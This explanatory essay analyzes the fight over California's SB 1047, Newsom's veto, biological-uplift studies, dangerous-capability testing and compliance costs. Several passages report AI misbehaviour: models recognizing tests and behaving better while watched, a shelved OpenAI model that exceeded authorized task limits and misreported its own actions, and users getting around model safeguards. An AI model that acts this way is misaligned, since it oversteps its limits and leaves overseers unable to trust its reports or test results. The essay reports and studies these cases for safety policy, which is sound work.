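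After the veto, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation asked the bill's opponents to act on the parts they had praised. In *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, MacKenzie singles out the whistleblower protections.

### Khanna and Pelosi

Ro Khanna issued his own statement on August 13, before the amendments. He agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation but called the bill "ineffective, punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses," according to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. He preferred to start with labels on AI-generated products, then pass stronger privacy rules and antitrust provisions. These measures would address misinformation and concentrated economic power, but none would require developers to check whether their models could help someone build a weapon. His claim about small businesses was mostly wrong even for the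 July text, because of its high compute thresholds.

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, did not sign the joint letter but released a statement within days. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and "more harmful than helpful" to California's effort to lead on AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property. She still opposed the bill after it was amended, saying on the radio on August 29, the day after the Assembly passed the final text, that it "does not do the job."

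Pelosi had no general objection to California making technology law. In 2018 she appeared beside Wiener to support his state bill on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and praised his "great leadership" (Pelosi 2018, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*).

### Why the Democrats disagreed

Pelosi and the eight signers were nine of California's 40 House Democrats, so the delegation did not oppose the bill as a group. Democrats in the state Assembly voted 46 to 7 for it. White and Korte (2024) reported in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, for Politico, that Lofgren had personally urged state lawmakers to reject the bill before a key vote.

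Lofgren and Eshoo pointed to their expertise in opposing the bill, citing 15 hearings on AI risks since 2019 and a committee staff that included scientists and engineers. Their expertise probably explains why they engaged with the details and noticed how little the available tests could show. It explains their conclusion less well, because Ted Lieu, a Californian with a computer science degree who had signed the extinction statement, did not join the letter, and Hinton and Bengio, who knew much more about the technology than anyone in Congress, supported the bill.

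Local interests may explain why some of the nine opposed the bill. Khanna, Lofgren and Eshoo represented Silicon Valley, and Pelosi represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. But Peters, who came from San Diego, and the other four signers represented districts outside the Bay Area. Wiener, who wrote the bill, had as strong a local reason as Pelosi to protect the industry, since he represented San Francisco in the state Senate.

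Whether donations influenced these members is harder to assess. Showing that they did would require knowing who gave money and when, and whether colleagues with similar donors acted differently. White and Korte describe the industry's political influence but give no contribution totals. They note that Ron Conway, an investor who fought the bill, had supported both Newsom and Wiener, who took opposite sides on it.

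Some people also suggested that Pelosi had a family motive. Politicians expected Wiener to run for her seat, possibly against her daughter, and White and Korte wrote that many saw her intervention as an attempt to weaken him. "They don't know what they're talking about," she said of Politico, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* reported that Wiener won the seat in November 2026, defeating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed. But that is weak evidence of her reasons in 2024, and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener's, had also asked for more work on the bill.

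The two groups of lawmakers also had different jobs. Lofgren and Eshoo were trying to write national AI policy, which a strong California law could have preempted in practice by setting the rules for the whole industry. White and Korte reported that state legislators had concluded Congress was too divided to keep up. For them, waiting had an obvious drawback. This difference is a better explanation than the others for the argument over who should legislate, although most of the delegation had the same federal role and stayed out of the dispute.

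### Newsom's veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29 with a three-page message. He did what the nine members of Congress wanted but rejected some of their reasoning. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing. He objected to how Wiener had designed the bill.

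The first objection was that size is a poor measure of risk. Newsom thought small, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 covered. This is a fair criticism. Biden's executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and SB 1047 had nothing similar. But the obvious remedy is to add dangerous small models to the law. The state would then have had to look for them among startups and university laboratories, which the $100 million minimum was meant to exempt. Newsom did not argue that the possible danger of small models made the largest ones safe, and it does not.

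Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He complained that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating AI by use, as IBM also proposed in 2023, suits hiring and lending better than biological weapons, where a general chatbot could give an attacker the same help as a laboratory tool.

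Newsom was partly right that the bill applied to basic functions. A developer would have had to assess a covered model before using it even for trivial work. But the duties applied once per model, to its developer, and a business that used someone else's model to summarize its email would have had none. A law based on how AI is used would have covered that business if it used AI for something important. Hospitals, banks and employers far outnumber the companies that can train a frontier model, so this approach too would probably have meant wider regulation.

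The third objection was that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security." That could have happened, especially after the August amendments removed the specialist division that might have caught weak tests. But Newsom offered no evidence that the public would be misled, and the same worry applies to any partial measure, including voluntary commitments. Outsiders could at least have checked a company's claims against the plans and audit reports published under the bill.

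Newsom also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of how their abilities are developing. He did not say what such a study would have to find before he would sign a law. He pointed to studies by state agencies and to work at the federal AI Safety Institute, which had signed its first agreements only a month earlier to test companies' models.

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 896, which requires California's Office of Emergency Services to analyze AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. The office was already examining threats to energy and would examine water and communications next, according to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024). SB 896 addressed one of the main dangers that SB 1047 targeted, but gave the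 work to the state instead of the developers. It was one of 17 AI bills Newsom signed that month, on subjects such as election deepfakes, children's safety and performers' digital likenesses.

### The politics of the veto

Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed the veto to a pressure campaign by the technology industry. Newsom had voiced concern for the industry that September in an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce and godfather to Newsom's oldest child. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness," he said. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry behind the largest swings in the state's income tax revenue. A former Wiener aide thought that angering technology donors would frighten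 anyone considering a run for president.

A governor can have ordinary reasons to worry about tax revenue, and a spokesman said Newsom rejected the idea that he had to be either the industry's friend or its enemy. The 17 bills he signed give that some support, though none required a frontier developer to test for catastrophic harms. Newsom also received divided advice, and he said his view of the bill could depend "on who the last person on the call was," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that Newsom may simply have considered a veto safer when he could not predict the bill's effects.

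### Wiener's response and the expert group

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message criticized his bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both criticisms can be true, because a rule based on model size could burden harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. But Newsom did not say what measure he would use instead, so legislators could not easily act on his objection.

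Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He said he would have welcomed Newsom's comments while the bill could still be amended, and told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office as the bill moved through the legislature. Newsom generally does not comment on pending bills. Wiener could not realistically reverse the veto, because an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate were enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short.

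Along with the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help the state develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They were to produce the analysis of frontier models and their risks that he had found missing.

Li's appointment annoyed the bill's supporters because she had publicly opposed the bill and had an AI startup. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, another of the bill's sponsors, doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li answered that it would be odd to design safeguards without people who build AI. If startup leaders and academics had a conflict of interest, she said, so did the leaders of large technology companies, who already had the most say.

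Olle's doubts proved too pessimistic. In June 2025 the group's final report warned that AI could cause "irreversible harms" without proper safeguards and found that AI was contributing more to chemical, biological and nuclear risks than before, according to Semafor's *California governor Gavin Newsom seeks AI guardrails* (2025). Wiener cited the report to support his narrower bill, SB 53, which included the kinds of whistleblower protection and public disclosure that Lofgren and Eshoo had endorsed.

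## Was the risk well enough evidenced, and could it be tested for?

Lofgren's objections to SB 1047 combined two questions that people in the debate often failed to separate: whether advanced models could add materially to catastrophic harm, and whether tests could detect it. A model might help someone make a weapon even if no available test could detect this, and a good test might show that a model adds no such risk. The first question affects whether a state needs a law, and the second affects what the law can sensibly require.

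Most of the controlled research is about biological weapons. Researchers measure a model's *uplift*, the help it gives beyond what people can get elsewhere. They usually compare people who have a model and the internet with people who have only the internet.

### What researchers knew in 2024

Two experiments published in January 2024 supplied much of the direct evidence available to legislators that year. In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three researchers role-play attackers planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

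Four experts then scored each plan for biology and four for security, on scales from 1 to 9. The overall score combined the two:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

With this formula, a strong score in one area cannot fully make up for failure in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it 2.37 overall, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

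Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough for an effective attack. The best plan came from an extra team skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, but the team owed its biology score mainly to published academic papers.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists, who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the biologists among them had a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. Everyone completed five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. None of the differences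 was statistically significant.

Lofgren also cited a 2024 analysis of open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. They argued that policymakers should look at *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. They found the research insufficient to determine how much risk open models added in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This supports Lofgren's view that the evidence was thin, but not the conclusion that the added risk was small.

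### Why these results did not show safety

A study that finds no significant difference may have shown that the model doesn't help, or it may have been too small to notice that it does. RAND's figures allow a rough check. The difference of −0.22 points had a t-value of −0.49, which implies a standard error of about 0.45. For 12 teams, the 95 percent confidence interval is therefore

−0.22 ± 2.23 × 0.45, or about −1.2 to +0.8

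The chatbots might have made the plans worse or improved them by almost a point. The internet-only plans averaged 3.52, so even that improvement would have left a typical plan with several flaws. The experiment was reasonable evidence that such teams could not yet produce a workable plan, but much weaker evidence that the chatbots gave them no help.

OpenAI compared groups of 25. With groups of that size, a standard one-sided test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, and OpenAI used a stricter threshold because it was making many comparisons. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if that had been the only measure tested. It also noted that ordinary statistical methods are designed mainly to limit false alarms, although a missed danger may do far more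 harm.

The experiments could have understated the danger in some ways and exaggerated it in others. One of RAND's chatbots refused many questions, so the results partly reflected safeguards that an attacker could remove from an open-weight model. But participants only had to write plans and answers, not make them work in a laboratory. RAND nevertheless announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024) thought this might overstate the findings of a study that had tested only planning. Mouton and colleagues had themselves cautioned that they did not measure how far the chatbots were from being useful to an attacker.

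No model known to exceed SB 1047's compute threshold came out until February 2025, so no experiment published before the veto could have tested the kind of model the bill was about.

The expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto addressed this problem in its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It borrowed the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific review led by Bengio. In this dilemma, precautions based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The group did not think policymakers had to wait for observed harm, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. The comparison overstates how predictable AI is, because physicists understand explosions far better than anyone understands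 what the next model will be able to do.

### Stronger safeguards and restricted releases

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI activated stronger biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent that July, also as a precaution.

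Neither company had shown that its model could take a novice through every step of making a weapon. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials had found Claude gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons, but that earlier studies of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants. Still, safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, so the decisions to adopt them show that both companies took the possibility seriously. Bommasani and colleagues judged that the evidence had grown even in the three months between the draft and final versions of their report.

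Similar signs appeared for cyberattacks in 2025, when Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level. The company thought a revision within months might cut the resources needed for major cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more.

By 2026 companies were restricting who could use some of their most capable models, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-5.6. In November, Anthropic released one model as two products (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. This lets defenders use abilities that the company withholds from the public. The company decides who qualifies, and the arrangement works only if the developer keeps the weights private.

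### Controlled studies with newer models

In the experiments published in 2026, results differed between work on a computer and work in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with access to 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better than they were.

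About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilled user could probably have gotten better results.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience used harmless materials to work on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people who could use leading models without the usual safety filters, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without models (6.6 percent).

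The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the participants with models, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Participants with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

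The researchers had planned the trial expecting 19 percent of the internet-only group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The results make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a considerable one is still possible.

Many biologists had taken comfort in *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire in the lab and cannot easily get from text. Later work suggests that tacit knowledge only partly explains the 2025 result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models,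 though it does not prove that novices would now finish the work.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet-only novices learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But most of them failed at later steps, so basic skills were not enough for the whole sequence.

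Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and recognize bad answers. They are fewer, but they start closer to being able to do harm.

Amazon ran a larger study of attack planning before releasing a model, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans, and specialists scored them without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10 percent of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with the model from the start and when they used it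 to revise an earlier plan.

The model met this standard for radiological weapons, such as devices that spread radioactive material, but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, then tested it again and found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is close to what supporters of SB 1047 wanted developers to do before a release. However, Amazon set its own standard, and that standard was hard to meet. A model that greatly helped people write a first plan but helped little with revisions would not have met it.

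Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) repeats the mistake that critics found in RAND's announcement. It describes a small trial comparing how well the company's Beam model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a virus. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and one unusual participant had a large effect on the result. Reflection still concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but finding no clear difference between two models does not show that both are harmless. If every developer measures marginal risk against the latest rival, each release may seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

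### Amodei's forecast and the word "hypothetical"

Amodei estimated in August 2024 that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, or between August 2025 and August 2027. The evidence so far fits the early part of his forecast moderately well. Within nine months his company could no longer rule out the danger, and by early 2026 novices with models were outperforming experts on some computer-based biology tasks. But no trial has shown that a model enables a novice to carry out the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Because he said "in as little as," the absence of such evidence by December 2026 does not refute his forecast.

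Opponents of SB 1047 often called the harms hypothetical. They were right in 2024 if they meant that nobody had used a frontier model to cause a biological catastrophe, and none of the later studies describes such an attack. But if they meant that the possibility was too remote to justify precautions, their position has become harder to defend, because leading developers have since taken costly precautions against it.

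Possible misuse has also now occurred outside experiments. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research in five cases. The company blocked these uses voluntarily. The research was not an attack, and most trials study novices rather than scientists, but the cases suggest that developers should also plan for misuse by people with training.

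### What a test can establish

A dangerous-capability evaluation can show that a model is able to give substantial help with a weapon. Failing to get that help doesn't prove the model lacks the ability, because testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. Test results therefore give a minimum estimate of the danger.

Testers also need to decide which version of the model to examine. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, recommend testing a model both without its safeguards, to see what it can do, and with them, to see what it will do for an ordinary customer. The combined results lead to different decisions:

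| | With safeguards, it reliably refuses dangerous requests | With safeguards, it often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safeguards, testers find no dangerous ability** | Probably safe to sell access or publish the weights | May be safe for now, but needs better safeguards before a stronger model |
| **Without safeguards, testers find a dangerous ability** | Restricted access may be safe; publishing the weights is not | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

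Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported test results for their models both with and without safeguards. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. Meta had reported in one sentence that it found no meaningful help for malicious users in Llama 3.1, but did not say whether the version it tested had safeguards. Independent evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards, so they could not check the companies' findings about the models' underlying abilities.

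SB 1047 did not explicitly require both tests, but its final text required a developer to account for users removing the safeguards, which would have been hard to do without testing the model without them.

Some models can also recognize when someone is testing them. Bommasani and colleagues noted that tests may therefore underestimate a model's dangers, since it may behave better when it recognizes a test. They considered the effects benign in mid-2025 but thought this ability might make it difficult to measure the risk of losing control of a model. A test of whether a model obeys its instructions is especially vulnerable, because the model can pass by behaving well until the test is over. Realistic tests and monitoring after release can help, but neither guarantees that testers see the model's usual behavior.

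A test result can also become outdated without any change to the model's weights. People find new ways around safeguards, connect models to software tools, and let them use more computing power on each problem. These changes can make a model more useful to an attacker than it was when it was tested. Fine-tuning can change an open-weight model further. A single test before release is therefore not enough for a model that people will use for years.

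Meta's complaint in 2024 that no agreed standards existed was still partly true two years later. Gupta and colleagues could set numerical thresholds before collecting their data, which OpenAI had not known how to do in January 2024. But the researchers expected those thresholds to need adjustment as models improve, and they cited a 2025 review that found that no company report met a common standard for chemical and biological tests. The California group described evaluation methods as "nascent and ad hoc." It proposed that policymakers create better evidence through transparency, independent testing and reports of harm, but it did not endorse or oppose any particular bill.

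### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected to use it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, the following month. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the limits of an authorized task, and the other tested whether it honestly reported what it had done.

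Unlike the biological studies, which measured what the model could help people do, these tests measured how it tended to behave. The tests were imperfect but still useful. OpenAI could tell that the new model was worse than the old one without a universal standard, and the result was clear enough to stop a major product. This weakens the argument that developers could not be expected to act on test results until the science had matured.

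The episode is less informative about models that pass. Doing as well as the previous model is reassuring only if that model was safe, and a model that hides its misconduct well might score better than one that hides it badly. Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI's account. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with OpenAI's decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. SB 1047 would also have left the first decision to the company, though the attorney general could have challenged it in court.

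### What would settle the two questions

The best evidence on whether models add materially to biological risk would come from a larger laboratory trial of current models without safeguards, again using harmless materials. It should include people with some biological training, and the researchers should decide beforehand how large an increase in success would matter. In the 2025 trial, 6.6 percent of the internet-only group completed the main sequence. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, each group would need about

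6.18 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 250 people

That is more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If such a trial found little or no benefit, the case for strict biological safeguards on those models would be much weaker. A clear benefit would make it hard to call the danger hypothetical. Even then, some uncertainty would remain, because nobody can ethically test whether participants would go on to build and use a real weapon. The results would also apply only to the models tested, and cyberattacks and loss of control would need separate studies.

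Developers could check whether the tests work by training several models, giving some of them a hidden dangerous ability or a habit of behaving well only during tests, and asking independent teams to identify the altered models. If the teams missed many of them, regulators should not treat a pass as strong evidence of safety. Developers and regulators would also need to compare test results with what happens after release, which requires companies to report serious incidents. The tests would deserve more trust if separate teams reached the same conclusions about a model and models that passed rarely caused the harms the tests were meant to predict.

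## Would testing rules and liability have hurt startups, open models and California?

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would cover startups, burden them with costs, and drive open models and whole companies out of California. Newsom vetoed the bill, so it never took effect. But researchers have since counted the largest models, supporters and critics of regulation have estimated what similar rules would cost, and a weaker California law has been in force since January 2026.

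### How many companies the bill would have covered

SB 1047 would have covered no known model in 2024. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it estimated that only two exceeded the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶. They were Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate and might also have qualified.

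The law would not have covered some leading models. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and Amodei said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so the model would have fallen below both thresholds.

When the Commerce Department proposed its permanent reporting rule in September 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded Biden's thresholds for models or computing clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies" (Federal Register, 2024).

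Developers increasingly withhold details such as parameter counts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so outsiders have to rely on projections for late 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 24 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2026, with a 90 percent range of 12 to 38. Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with roughly 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one.

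Both projections date from spring 2025, and the lower figures now look more likely. In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, hardly more than Grok-3. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for this: companies did not have enough chips to tie up for months on one run, and they had found that extra training in reasoning improved existing models more cheaply. OpenAI used less computation to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. However, a company may have trained something much larger without announcing it, and SB 1047 would have applied to models that a developer used only internally.

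Each laboratory trains several models, so there are far fewer developers than models. Epoch AI describes five laboratories as the frontier of AI computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI. A few other companies could probably have paid for a covered model, but the bill would have applied to a handful of developers in its first two years, as Wiener said it would.

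### Would the thresholds soon have caught startups?

Jaikumar Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz predicted in August 2024 that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. He thought it a "virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups, because the computation used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year.

He counted three models at the start by using the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and by that measure he was roughly right. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has twelve models at or above that level, though several already existed when he wrote. By the threshold that applied to new models, he should have started from zero, and the total a year later was one or two.

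His growth rate can also be applied to a startup. Suppose that a company trained a model with 10²⁴ operations in August 2024, a hundredth of the threshold, and then increased its training compute 4.1-fold every year. It would reach 10²⁶ after

ln(10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 3.3 years

or in late 2027. If the bill had used only a compute threshold, Ramaswamy's warning would have been reasonable. Wiener added the $100 million condition for this reason. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

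The number of startups the condition would have kept out depends on how fast computation gets cheaper. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Fortune (2024) that training compute was growing fourfold a year while efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3, so costs roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives later figures for annual growth, 4.4 times for compute and 2.4 times for spending, which imply that the price per operation falls by a factor of about 1.8 a year. This estimate is rough because the two growth rates describe somewhat different groups of models.

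At an assumed $1 an hour, the 220 million A100 chip-hours needed for 10²⁶ operations cost $220 million in 2024. By late 2027, the same run would cost about $93 million at the slower rate of improvement and $30 million at the faster one. Either way, the startup would pass the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, so the law would not apply. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $187 million at the slower rate, and the law would apply, but a company that spends that much on computation for one model is no longer small. At the faster rate, it would cost $61 million, and the law would still not apply.

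Some covered companies would still have been startups, as investors use the term. xAI, for example, was less than two years old when it released Grok-3. The bill would have covered young companies with enormous funding, but its cost condition would have excluded most other young companies.

Chamber of Progress, an industry group, argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill unfairly favored large companies because they use derivative models, while startups build the frontier models, which would have carried heavier duties. The evidence points the other way, since the largest companies train most frontier models and the startups that build on them would mostly have had no duties.

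### What compliance would have cost

No official estimate of SB 1047's cost to developers played much part in the debate. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) supported its economic case with forecasts such as McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year across the uses it studied. That estimate of AI's potential value would be relevant only if the bill prevented a noticeable part of the gain.

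The most detailed cost estimate for a similar law came from The Future Society, a group that wanted stricter rules. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a draft section of the European law that would have required testing, outside evaluation, documentation and quality management. It assumed that a developer would hire five extra people at San Francisco salaries for at least three months, and longer for larger models. The total came to about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

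The group described this as 0.07 percent of the investment in such a model. That share is low partly because the investment, about €2 billion, includes buying the whole computing cluster. SB 1047 measured a model's cost by the price of renting the computation, so the bill's $100 million minimum is a fairer comparison.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, was more skeptical of regulation. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) took the Commerce Department's estimate that its reporting rule would require 5,000 hours of work a year in total and divided it among 15 companies. Trade groups had told the department that its estimate was much too low. Rinehart also cited Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who put the annual cost per company in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

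Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, examined a New York bill that at the time resembled SB 1047 and required testing, audits and incident reports. He asked several chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply.

The table converts hours to dollars at $395 an hour, a market rate for software engineers that Rinehart used elsewhere. This is about four times the hourly rate California's economists assumed for a lawyer.

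| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Cost per developer | Share of a $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Draft EU rules, for one model of 10²⁶ operations | About €1.4 million | About 1.5 percent |
| Commerce Department | Biden's reporting rule, each year | 333 hours if 15 companies share the total | 0.1 percent |
| Peko Wan | The same rule, each year | $570,000 to $815,500 | 0.6 to 0.8 percent |
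| Rinehart, using chatbots | New York's 2025 draft, first year | 1,070 to 2,810 hours | 0.4 to 1.1 percent |

None of these estimates is a measurement of SB 1047, and the chatbot figures are especially weak. When Rinehart asked about the Commerce Department's rule, Claude estimated 1,140 hours for the first year and ChatGPT estimated 280. But people with opposing views of regulation, using different methods, all put the burden at a small share of the cost of the cheapest model the bill could have covered. The burden would have been trivial for the largest developers. OpenAI, for example, committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

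The Future Society's figures also support part of the small-company objection. It estimated that testing and paperwork would cost about €824,000 for a model trained with a hundredth of the computation, only 42 percent less than for the larger model. That was 1.34 percent of a much smaller investment. Because these costs fall far less than computation does, a rule without a high threshold would weigh mostly on small firms.

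The estimates leave out some potentially larger expenses. SB 1047 required protection against sophisticated attackers, which could cost far more than documentation. A court order delaying a major release by a month could cost more than everything in the table. But the bill's supporters pointed out in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that many leading developers already did similar testing, so not all of the cost would have been new.

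### What the bill would have added to existing liability

Without SB 1047, people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused their injury. Judges sometimes explain reasonable precautions with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

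B < P × L

Here L is the size of the loss and P is how much the precaution reduces its probability. Suppose a $2 million test would reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 1,000. The expected benefit is $10 million, so skipping the test looks negligent. If the test would reduce the chance by only one in 10,000, the expected benefit is $1 million and skipping it looks reasonable. In 2024 nobody could estimate P for a frontier model to within a factor of ten, so two careful judges might have reached opposite conclusions.

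A lawsuit against a developer is harder to win when someone else misused the model. When a criminal deliberately causes harm, courts often excuse others who contributed to it, unless they should have foreseen the crime. A developer would struggle to claim surprise if its own tests had shown that its model could help build a weapon, but might find it easier if it had never tested. Existing law therefore gives a cynical developer some reason not to test. SB 1047 would have removed that advantage by requiring developers to test their models and keep a record of the tests.

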